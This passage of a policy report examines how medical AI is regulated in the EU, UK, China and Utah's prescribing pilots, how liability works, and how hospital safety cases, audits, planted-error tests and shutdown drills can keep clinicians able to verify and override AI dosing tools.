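The EU's AI Act generally treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The same body checks compliance with both laws, so a maker does not need two certificates. The Act also requires most developers of foundation models to give documentation to the companies that build on those models, a step the FDA's paper would leave voluntary.

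Article 14 was due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it will now apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients.

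The duty could also weaken for medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed removing them from the products directly subject to the high-risk requirements. If that becomes law, Article 14 would affect them only through later rules made under device legislation. Manufacturers see this as a way to avoid duplication, but device law has no equally explicit provision on automation bias or override.

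### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no general AI act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical AI under device rules from 2002, which let the makers of some lower-risk software certify it themselves. In 2025, the agency set up a national commission to recommend a new framework. England already places duties on buyers as well as makers. An NHS organisation that introduces a health IT system must have a clinical safety officer and keep a safety case for the system.

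China has stricter rules on prescribing. In 2022, its National Health Commission issued trial rules for online care that require the treating doctor to write the prescription personally, forbid AI from generating one automatically, and forbid software from replacing the doctor. These rules keep a person responsible for each case, but they prevent experiments like those now under way in Utah.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

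#### Doctronic

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, which can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. Each company must submit a safety plan and operate under monitoring, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). On 6 January 2026, the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written.

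*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system in which a chatbot asks patients about their medicine and health. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. The state hopes the system will reduce clinicians' workload and help patients avoid gaps in treatment.

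The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The board demanded an immediate halt and warned that automatic renewals bypass important clinical safeguards, according to Medical Economics (2026). A renewal can look routine even when the patient's condition has changed. For example, if a patient's kidneys have weakened since the last prescription, the pharmacy database will still show the old dose.

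*Medical licensing board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*, from News From The States, reports that state officials refused to stop the pilot, replying that it was still in its first phase, in which a practitioner had to approve every renewal. Headlines about renewals "without a doctor" were therefore premature. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to users who deliberately tried to trick it.

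Officials then considered whether Doctronic should need access to each patient's existing health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) compares the advantages of such access with the information prescribers elsewhere usually have when they renew a medicine. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may renew a prescription without reading the whole record. The state later kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list.

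Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans had matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. This is the most widely quoted agreement rate, but it does not come from the pilot, and urgent care involves different decisions from renewing a long-term medicine. The rate amounts to four mismatches, and if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could be as low as about 98%. The figure also doesn't show whether the four mismatches were harmless differences of opinion or dangerous mistakes.

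Utah has since published data from the pilot itself, and Medical Economics reported in May that the first results suggested it was working. But because of automation bias, practitioners' agreement with the software during the first phase would be weak evidence for removing the doctor. A better test would have practitioners decide before seeing the software's answer and include some patients whose prescriptions should not be renewed.

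#### Nolla Health

Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its software starts treatment. Since 5 October 2026, the company has offered Utah patients prescriptions for eight acne medicines, all applied to the skin. The patient scans their face with an app and enters their medical history. HealthDay (2026) reports that the software scores the acne, chooses a medicine and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

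Human review decreases as the pilot grows.

| Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Weekly, after the prescriptions have gone out |
| All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

The software becomes autonomous with the 101st patient. From then on, a review can correct a later prescription or lead to a warning, but it cannot stop the patient from getting the medicine.

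The first 500 patients can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If none of them received a seriously wrong prescription, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Monthly checks would add little. If Nolla later issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, a physician who checks a random 10% has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the wrong ones. On average, nine of the ten will go unchecked. If only one prescription is wrong, her chance of seeing it is 10%.

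That may be acceptable for acne creams, because their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some are already available without a prescription. The app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit. The same schedule would be much harder to justify for a blood thinner. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, doubts that AI can meet the standard required to practise medicine on its own.

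Nolla also met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Utah has approved two more pilots, including one in which a company called August AI would refill medicines for people with long-term conditions. Both companies need written permission before they reduce human oversight. This safeguard is useful if regulators ask for evidence each time, instead of treating a certain number of patients as proof of safety.

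Utah can waive only its own laws. Software that analyses a face and recommends treatment to a patient appears to count as a device under the FDA's criteria, because it uses an image and because its user is not a health professional. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software, so counting as a device does not by itself make the pilot unlawful.

### Liability for following or rejecting AI

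In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor departed from the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and that this caused an injury. Neither following an AI's recommendation nor overriding it is a defence in itself.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines when doctors may be liable for following or rejecting an AI's recommendation. Suppose the usual dose of a drug is 5 mg and the software recommends 15 mg for an unusual patient. A doctor who gives 5 mg is fairly safe from a lawsuit, even if 15 mg would have saved the patient. If she gives 15 mg and the patient is injured, she may be liable. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. This reduces the risk from strange recommendations,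 but it also loses some of the benefit of a system that is better than usual practice. This could change if courts begin to treat following a well-tested system as part of the standard of care.

The incentive is different when software flags something that a doctor dismisses. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to judge, as mock jurors, a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. That would give radiologists a reason to order the defensive extra tests that Sánchez suspects. Mock jurors read a short summary and do not deliberate for days, so real verdicts may differ.

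On 9 November 2026, American Medical Association delegates voted to lobby for laws that would protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. They also want vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

Protecting doctors who reject AI advice would make it easier for them to override wrong recommendations. But it would also protect doctors who carelessly ignored correct ones, and in the Kenyan trial, failing to act on good advice was the more common problem. A law could instead protect doctors who recorded a sensible reason for accepting or rejecting the advice.

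Patients can also sue the manufacturer. US courts bar many such claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review, but nearly all AI devices go through a lighter review that bars fewer claims. The patient still has to show that the software was defective, which is difficult if the model is secret and usually performs well. The EU has tried to make this easier with a directive that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows courts to presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

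Liability is less certain with autonomous systems. Nolla's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Once prior review ends, that clinician may never have seen the patient or the decision. The waiver of Utah's licensing rule does not by itself settle whether an injured patient should sue the clinician, the company or both.

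### What product rules leave out

Device regulators assess products individually, asking whether each is safe and effective for its intended use. A product can pass regardless of how many hospitals use it. The FDA can therefore approve ten products that all depend on the same foundation model without anyone assessing what would happen if that model failed.

Product rules also contain little about fallbacks. The AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, and US privacy law requires hospitals to have an emergency plan for systems that hold patient data. Such a plan can restore the records without providing anyone to read the scans. The Legal 500 advises investors to ask whether a company has a workable fallback if its foundation-model supplier changes the technology or the terms. Hospitals have at least as much reason to ask this, but no regulator seems to require them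 to ask it about each AI tool they depend on.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to be competent, but the Act does not require hospitals to test whether they can still do the work without the system. A radiologist could be fully trained to use the software but not have read a mammogram without it for five years.

Financial law deals with the first two gaps more directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to assess whether they rely too heavily on one technology supplier. For critical functions, they must also have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting their own services. European supervisors can designate suppliers as critical to the financial system, inspect them and fine those that do not cooperate. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and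 Microsoft.

A supplier's designation depends partly on how many financial firms rely on it and how easily they could replace it. Health care lacks comparable information about its foundation-model suppliers.

No health regulator appears to have designated an AI developer in this way. The United States classes health care as critical infrastructure, but that does not let the FDA inspect a foundation-model company just because many hospitals depend on it. The EU's main cybersecurity law covers hospitals, device makers and cloud providers, but it concerns security more than the quality of medical advice. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, comes closer because it would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, including health care.

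Copying the financial rules would solve only part of the problem. Supervisors could require a supplier to report outages, announce changes and help customers move elsewhere, but they would not learn whether its model recommends the right dose. The rules would also cost money, and a general AI company that earns little from hospitals might respond by forbidding medical use. A health regulator could start more cheaply by requiring device makers to report which foundation model and cloud host each product uses. It would then at least know how many hospitals one failure could affect.

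## How could assurance keep clinicians able to verify and override?

Device rules do not require a hospital to show that its staff can catch an AI system's errors or manage without the system. A hospital can set that requirement itself by not turning on a system until someone has written a convincing safety case for it.

### What a safety case contains

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A small one for the checkable apixaban screen might look like this:

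- Claim: doctors who use the screen will not give a wrong dose because of an outdated weight.
- Argument: the screen shows the date of the weight, so doctors will notice an old one and weigh the patient again.
- Evidence: in 100 practice cases with an old weight, doctors noticed it in 92.
- Assumptions: every ward has working scales, and doctors have a minute to use them.
- Person who may reject the case: a senior pharmacist who had no part in buying the software.

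The assumptions matter as much as the evidence. If a ward's scales are broken, the claim is false there, even though the test was sound. *Artificial intelligence in health care* cites the Health Foundation, a British charity, for the view that writing a safety case exposes such unstated assumptions so that others can challenge them.

The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases, and British railways, petrochemical plants and the military adopted them later, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. Safety cases differ from compliance checks, which treat a product as safe if its maker followed certain technical standards. A dosing program could meet every software standard and still be unsafe in a hospital whose records often contain outdated patient weights.

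Somebody must also be free to reject the case. The maker wants to sell the product, and the hospital's managers may already have promised savings from it, so both have reasons to find a weak argument convincing.

### Existing schemes and the evidence for them

#### The NHS standards

England has had safety standards for health software since 2009. A product's maker must write a safety case under DCB0129, which can serve every customer. Each organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital, must write another for its own setting under DCB0160. A clinical safety officer, usually a clinician with training in digital risk, oversees the work.

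Most NHS organisations don't fully follow the clinical safety standards. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 of them. The replies covered 14,747 deployments of digital tools of all kinds, not only AI. Among the deployments with enough data to judge, 17.3% had both safety cases and 70.1% had neither.

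According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, organisations currently only have to "have regard to" the standards, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe them as legal requirements. NHS England adds that new powers would allow future versions to bind both hospitals and suppliers.

A tool without a safety case is not necessarily dangerous. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for years. In one supplier's version of QRISK2, which estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke, a coding error gave wrong scores to at least 260,000 people and was not discovered or acted on for seven years. It is unclear whether a safety case would have revealed the error sooner. The study counted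 documents rather than injuries, and nobody seems to have compared patients' outcomes between hospitals that follow the standards and hospitals that don't.

The standards also fit AI poorly. Khozam (2025) points out in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* that they assume software behaves consistently and that testing reveals all its risks. NHS England accepts that they do not adequately address AI. Its consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

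#### AMLAS

AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York, is meant for machine learning. Developers first decide what the model must do to keep the system safe, then turn that into measurable requirements. They collect suitable data, train the model, test it against the requirements, and check that it still works once installed. At each stage they write part of the safety argument, and a bad result can send them back to an earlier stage.

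For cancer-screening software, a requirement might set a minimum share of cancers the model detects and a maximum rate of false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to consider how well human experts do and how closely a clinician will check the output. If the system's safety depends on that clinician, the developers must allow for automation bias.

AMLAS covers the machine-learning component but not the hospital's fallback, and it focuses on models that learn from a fixed set of labelled cases. A company that builds on someone else's foundation model would struggle with the data and training stages, because it may know little about either.

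*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the experimental program that suggests fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. It defined four kinds of dangerous dosing, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. In old records, doctors had made one of these dangerous choices at 2.2% of the points where they could have changed the dose, and the original AI Clinician would have done so at 2.0%. Retraining it with a penalty for each dangerous choice lowered its figure to 1.9%.

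The method therefore identified a hazard and made it somewhat rarer. But the retrained program still recommended 18,929 doses that its developers had defined as dangerous. A simple rule that withheld those recommendations and called a doctor would have stopped all of them. The comparison with doctors is also uncertain, because some doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that were missing from the records. The study treated no patients, so it cannot show whether AMLAS prevents harm.

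#### American guidance and incident reports

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It advises hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, test tools for risk and bias, monitor them after installation, train staff and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals choose their own thresholds. There appears to be no study of whether hospitals that follow it harm fewer patients.

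ECRI (2026) has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972, and in August it added a way to report AI errors. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said on 18 November that AI reports had begun to arrive. He also said that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals, but he gave no timetable.

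Incident reports cannot show how often an AI system is wrong, because people can't report errors they don't recognise. When ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety or risk, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had. Even when harm occurs, about half of cases go unreported, according to figures from a US government watchdog in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). Reports are still useful because every other hospital with the same product can learn about a fault from one good description of it.

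### A safety case for a dosing service

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI product to calculate doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections. Too little may fail to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys. The product uses a foundation model to find relevant facts in doctors' notes and the maker's own model to calculate the dose. A pharmacist approves every dose, about 1,000 a month.

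The top claim is that patients stay safe whether the model is right, wrong, changed or absent. The hospital counts a dose as dangerous if two pharmacists, working independently with correct data, would both refuse to give it. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to set its own.

| The model is | Evidence | Threshold | Responsible | Action on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
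| Right | Silent trial on 600 local doses; audit of overrides | Reaches the target blood level at least as often as pharmacists do; staff override no more than 3% of sound doses | Chief pharmacist | Delay the launch, or find out why staff reject good doses |
| Wrong | 60 planted errors; monthly review of doses | Staff catch at least 54 planted errors; the review finds no dangerous dose that staff approved | Clinical safety officer | A second pharmacist checks every dose until staff pass a new test |
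| Changed | Version number on every dose; retest on 600 stored cases | No dangerous dose in the retest; no change without notice | Maker for notice, safety officer for the retest | Return to the old version or suspend the service |
| Absent | Shutdown drill every three months; yearly test without AI | 95% of doses given within an hour of the due time; unassisted accuracy no more than five points below its level at launch | Medical director | Add staff or training, and stop any cuts to pharmacists' posts |

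#### When the model is right

In a silent trial, the model calculates doses for local patients, but nobody treating them sees those doses, and pharmacists dose as usual. The trial shows how the model performs on the hospital's own patients and records before it can harm anyone.

Vancomycin is a good drug for such a trial because a blood test helps to show what a different dose would have done. Doctors often aim for a daily exposure, a measure of how much drug is in the blood over 24 hours, of 400 to 600 mg·h/L. Exposure equals the daily dose divided by the rate at which the patient's body clears the drug. If a patient receives 2,000 mg a day and the test shows an exposure of 500, the clearance is:

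2,000 ÷ 500 = 4 litres an hour

If the model had recommended 3,000 mg, the exposure would have been about 3,000 ÷ 4 = 750, which is too high. The estimate is approximate because clearance changes with the patient's kidney function. Clinicians have no comparable test for sepsis doses recommended by a learned model.

A correct dose from the software helps only if the pharmacist accepts it, so the hospital also has to audit overrides. If the pharmacists perform like the clinicians in the earlier example of a 98% accurate system, they will override about 37 of 1,000 doses, and 29 of those doses will have been correct. A reviewer who doesn't know which dose came from the software and which from the pharmacist can identify most of these mistaken overrides.

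#### When the model is wrong

An audit of the 37 overrides would miss the errors that matter most here, the 12 wrong doses that clinicians accepted. The hospital therefore has to audit accepted doses too. But a random sample of 100 of the 963 accepted doses would include about one of the 12 on average, and about three times in ten it would include none, so the hospital would need many months of audits to learn how often its pharmacists catch errors.

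Planted errors show much sooner whether pharmacists catch wrong doses. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker questions how much protection a nominal human review provides. Requiring a pharmacist to approve every dose does not show a hospital whether she notices the wrong ones. The safety officer could add fictional patients with wrong doses to the pharmacists' normal queue and count how many of those doses they reject. No real patient's treatment depends on the result, but the pharmacy system must block the fictional orders in case someone approves one.

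The planted errors have to resemble the ones the model makes. If they are all tenfold overdoses, a high score doesn't show that pharmacists can catch a dose calculated from an outdated body weight. The silent trial is a good source of realistic examples. The queue also needs fictional patients with correct doses, or pharmacists could pass by rejecting anything unfamiliar.

Sixty planted errors give only a rough measure of how often pharmacists catch errors. If they catch 54, or 90%, their true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%. A separate program with fixed dose limits should therefore block the most extreme doses, whatever the pharmacist decides.

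#### When the model changes

The hospital's contract should fix the version of every part of the product, including the foundation model that reads the notes. If the maker fixes only the version of its own dosing model, it could truthfully tell the hospital that the dosing model had not changed even after its supplier had replaced the foundation model.

Before any update goes live, the safety officer runs the new version on 600 stored cases with known good doses. The maker should not have these cases, because it could adjust the product to pass. Some cases should be recent, and some should come from patients for whom errors are likely, such as those with failing kidneys. After this test, one ward uses the update for a week or two before the others do.

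A model can also become less accurate without an update, so the hospital needs to watch its results. If staff measure 400 blood levels a month and 60% are normally within the target range, that share would rarely fall below about 53% by chance. The hospital should investigate a lower figure, even if no pharmacist has complained.

#### When the model is absent

Every three months, the hospital switches the service off for a shift and pharmacists calculate doses from a printed table. Vancomycin is usually due every 8 to 12 hours, so most patients can tolerate an hour's delay. The drill should include a night shift, when there are fewer pharmacists.

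A drill measures speed better than accuracy, because few patients need a dose during one shift. To measure accuracy, the hospital could have each of its 20 pharmacists work through 30 practice cases without AI before the launch and again every year. With 600 answers each time, the hospital would have about a 75% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, ignoring differences between pharmacists.

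If the department fails, managers must not use the time AI has saved to justify cutting pharmacists' posts. Of the actions in the table, this is the most important for preventing dependence, and managers have the most reason to resist it.

#### Authority to stop and restart

Schabacker wants hospitals to settle who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding an output, suspending the tool across a unit, and restarting it. In the dosing service, any pharmacist can override a dose, and the duty pharmacist can suspend the whole service at any hour without asking a manager. Only the clinical safety officer can restart it, after a retest.

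Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it because a mistaken stop usually does much less harm. If the hospital has a working fallback, an unnecessary suspension means a few hours of slower work, while a premature restart could repeat the error that caused the suspension. The balance of risks would be different for a service with no safe fallback, but a hospital in that position has already failed the fourth part of the safety case.

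### What a sample can detect

Each month, a pharmacist reviews a random 100 of the 1,000 doses. Suppose one dose in 200 is dangerous. The chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

So the review would miss the problem in about six months out of ten, assuming the reviewer recognises every dangerous dose she sees. If she recognises only 80% of them, the chance of finding one in a given month falls to about 33%.

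If a hospital checks n cases and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Doses reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one 1-in-200 error | Highest rate still plausible if there were none |
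|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 3% |
| 300 | 78% | 1% |
| 600 | 95% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.3% |

This is why the silent trial and the retest each use 600 cases. Even if 600 cases produce no dangerous recommendations, the true rate could be as high as 0.5%, or five a month. If pharmacists catch 90% of them, about six a year would still reach patients. If they catch only 80%, which is also consistent with the planted-error test, about 12 would. To judge whether that is acceptable, the hospital needs to know how many dangerous doses its pharmacists gave without the software, so it should count those during the silent trial.

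A random sample may include too few patients from a small group to estimate their error rate precisely. If 2% of doses are for patients on dialysis, a random sample of 600 doses will include about 12 for dialysis patients. Even if none of those 12 has an error, the error rate for dialysis patients could still be as high as 22%. The hospital should deliberately include more dialysis patients in the trial.

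For monthly monitoring, it makes sense to look first where errors are likely. Suppose 60 of the month's 1,000 doses either led to an abnormal blood level or were questioned by staff, and each dangerous dose has a 40% chance of being among them. In a month with five dangerous doses, a reviewer who checks all 60 has a 92% chance of finding at least one, compared with about 40% if she checks 100 at random. She would still need to check some random doses, because she can't use the 60 to estimate the overall error rate or detect a fault that doesn't show up in the blood tests.

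### Who owes what to whom

A hospital can't support all four parts of this safety case alone. It can test its own pharmacists, but it can't find out which foundation model processes its notes unless the maker discloses it.

| Party | Information it should disclose | Work it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-model supplier | Version, known medical failures, planned changes and retirement dates | Keep the old version available while customers test the new one |
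| Product maker | Safety case, test results, and the foundation model, cloud host and main datasets behind the product | Fix the version, retest after changes and warn every customer of a fault |
| Hospital | Errors and suspensions, to the maker and a reporting body | Test locally, audit overrides, keep a fallback and name who can stop the service |
| Regulator | Faults that could affect other hospitals | Keep a register of shared components, compare hospitals' results and order a suspension if necessary |

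Disclosing shared components helps keep hospitals from relying on checks that aren't independent. Suppose the hospital buys a second program from another company to check the vancomycin doses. If both programs use the same foundation model to read notes, both may miss the same sentence about a patient's kidneys, and the second will confirm the first one's mistake. Unless both companies disclosed which model they use, the hospital would count this as an independent check.

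Assurance is weakest at the foundation-model supplier, which often has no contract with the hospital. *FDA in Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, recommends that device makers use contracts and technical measures to manage the risks of models they did not build. A maker could insist on notice of changes, or run its own copy of the model if the developer allows it. That copy would not change suddenly, but the maker would be responsible for keeping it secure and up to date.

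A regulator also needs a way to combine small clues from many hospitals. Lipskiy and Flowerday suggest an approach borrowed from disease surveillance, in which most hospitals would supply routine figures and incident reports, while a few "sentinel" hospitals with more staff would review cases in depth. The regulator would set in advance what triggers a response. For example, a single report of a dangerous dose might lead the maker to investigate, and the same fault at two hospitals might lead to a warning to all customers within a day. The proposal is sensible, but they report no trial of it.

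### Objections to assurance

#### Cost to small hospitals

Assurance takes time that small hospitals don't have. At five minutes a dose, a pharmacist would need about 50 hours to review the 600 doses in the silent trial, then eight hours a month for random checks. The NHS hospital trusts that responded to Oskrochi and colleagues had an average of 107 digital tools. If each tool needed 50 hours of review, a trust with 107 tools would need about three full-time staff for a year, not counting retests after updates.

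Hospitals should therefore do this much work only for tools that could seriously harm patients. NHS England's focus groups widely supported such a tiered approach. A tool that drafts letters might need only a short safety case and an occasional check.

Hospitals could reduce the cost further by sharing the work. A hospital that gives 50 doses of vancomycin a month would take a year to collect 600 cases, but 12 such hospitals with the same product could do it in a month. Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of manufacturers' safety cases and a way for hospitals to share their own assessments. Each hospital would still have to do some of the work itself. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model needed very different alarm thresholds in different health systems, and a drill at one hospital doesn't test whether night staff at another can find the printed table. A hospital that can't afford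 even this could use the software without dismissing anyone who can do the work by hand, or choose a simpler calculator that its pharmacists can check.

#### Paperwork without safety

Critics of safety cases have a strong example in the British Nimrod military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. He concluded that a careful job would have revealed the danger.

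Health care shows some of the same signs. Oskrochi and colleagues describe safety cases that are barely altered templates, that a hospital copied from elsewhere, or that nobody updated after the software changed. Clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training. More documents will not necessarily help. AMLAS alone already produces 34 items of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for a car's emergency braking system.

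The dosing case is meant to avoid this by relying on tests that the service can fail. A hospital can't pass a shutdown drill by copying another hospital's document. Managers could still choose easy planted errors or lower a threshold after a bad result, so the hospital should record its thresholds before each test and have an outsider check some of the tests. A regulator could also ask how often a hospital's safety cases have delayed, changed or stopped a tool, because a hospital where this has never happened has either bought only excellent products or has nobody who rejects bad ones.

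None of this proves that patients would be safer. Researchers could test this by introducing the full programme to hospitals in random order and comparing how often dangerous doses occur with and without it.

#### Suppliers' secrecy

Most of the tests in the dosing case can be done without the maker's secrets. A hospital can run a silent trial, plant errors and rehearse a shutdown without knowing how the model works. It does need the maker to provide the version number, the test results, the known faults and the names of the shared components. Makers have legitimate reasons to protect their code and training data, and a model is easier to copy if its developer publishes everything.

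DCB0129 requires manufacturers to make their safety case report available to customers, but Safehand (2025), a consultancy, writes that some are slow to do so and that NHS hospitals can struggle to find out when a new release is coming. Schabacker compares the disclosure he wants to a nutrition label, which lists what is in the food without giving the recipe. A large hospital group can refuse to buy a product without this disclosure, but a small hospital has little bargaining power, so a legal duty to disclose would help small hospitals most.

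#### Delay of useful tools

Patients can also die because a hospital waits for evidence. If Kaiser's hourly risk scores save 500 lives a year, a one-month delay in introducing them would have led to about 40 more deaths.

The delay does much less harm in the vancomycin service. At 1,000 doses a month, the silent trial takes about 18 days. If the software would prevent two dangerous doses a month, roughly one more patient receives such a dose because of the trial. If the software has a hidden fault that affects one dose in 200, launching it untested would expose about three patients to a wrong recommendation in the same 18 days, and more every month until somebody noticed.

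The length of the trial should therefore depend on how good the existing evidence is. For a tool that has already saved lives in a randomised trial at similar hospitals, a short local check and close monitoring after launch would be reasonable. A dosing model with only retrospective results should have to complete the silent trial first. In either case, the hospital can use the trial period to prepare its fallback and name the person who can stop the service, so those steps need not delay treatment.
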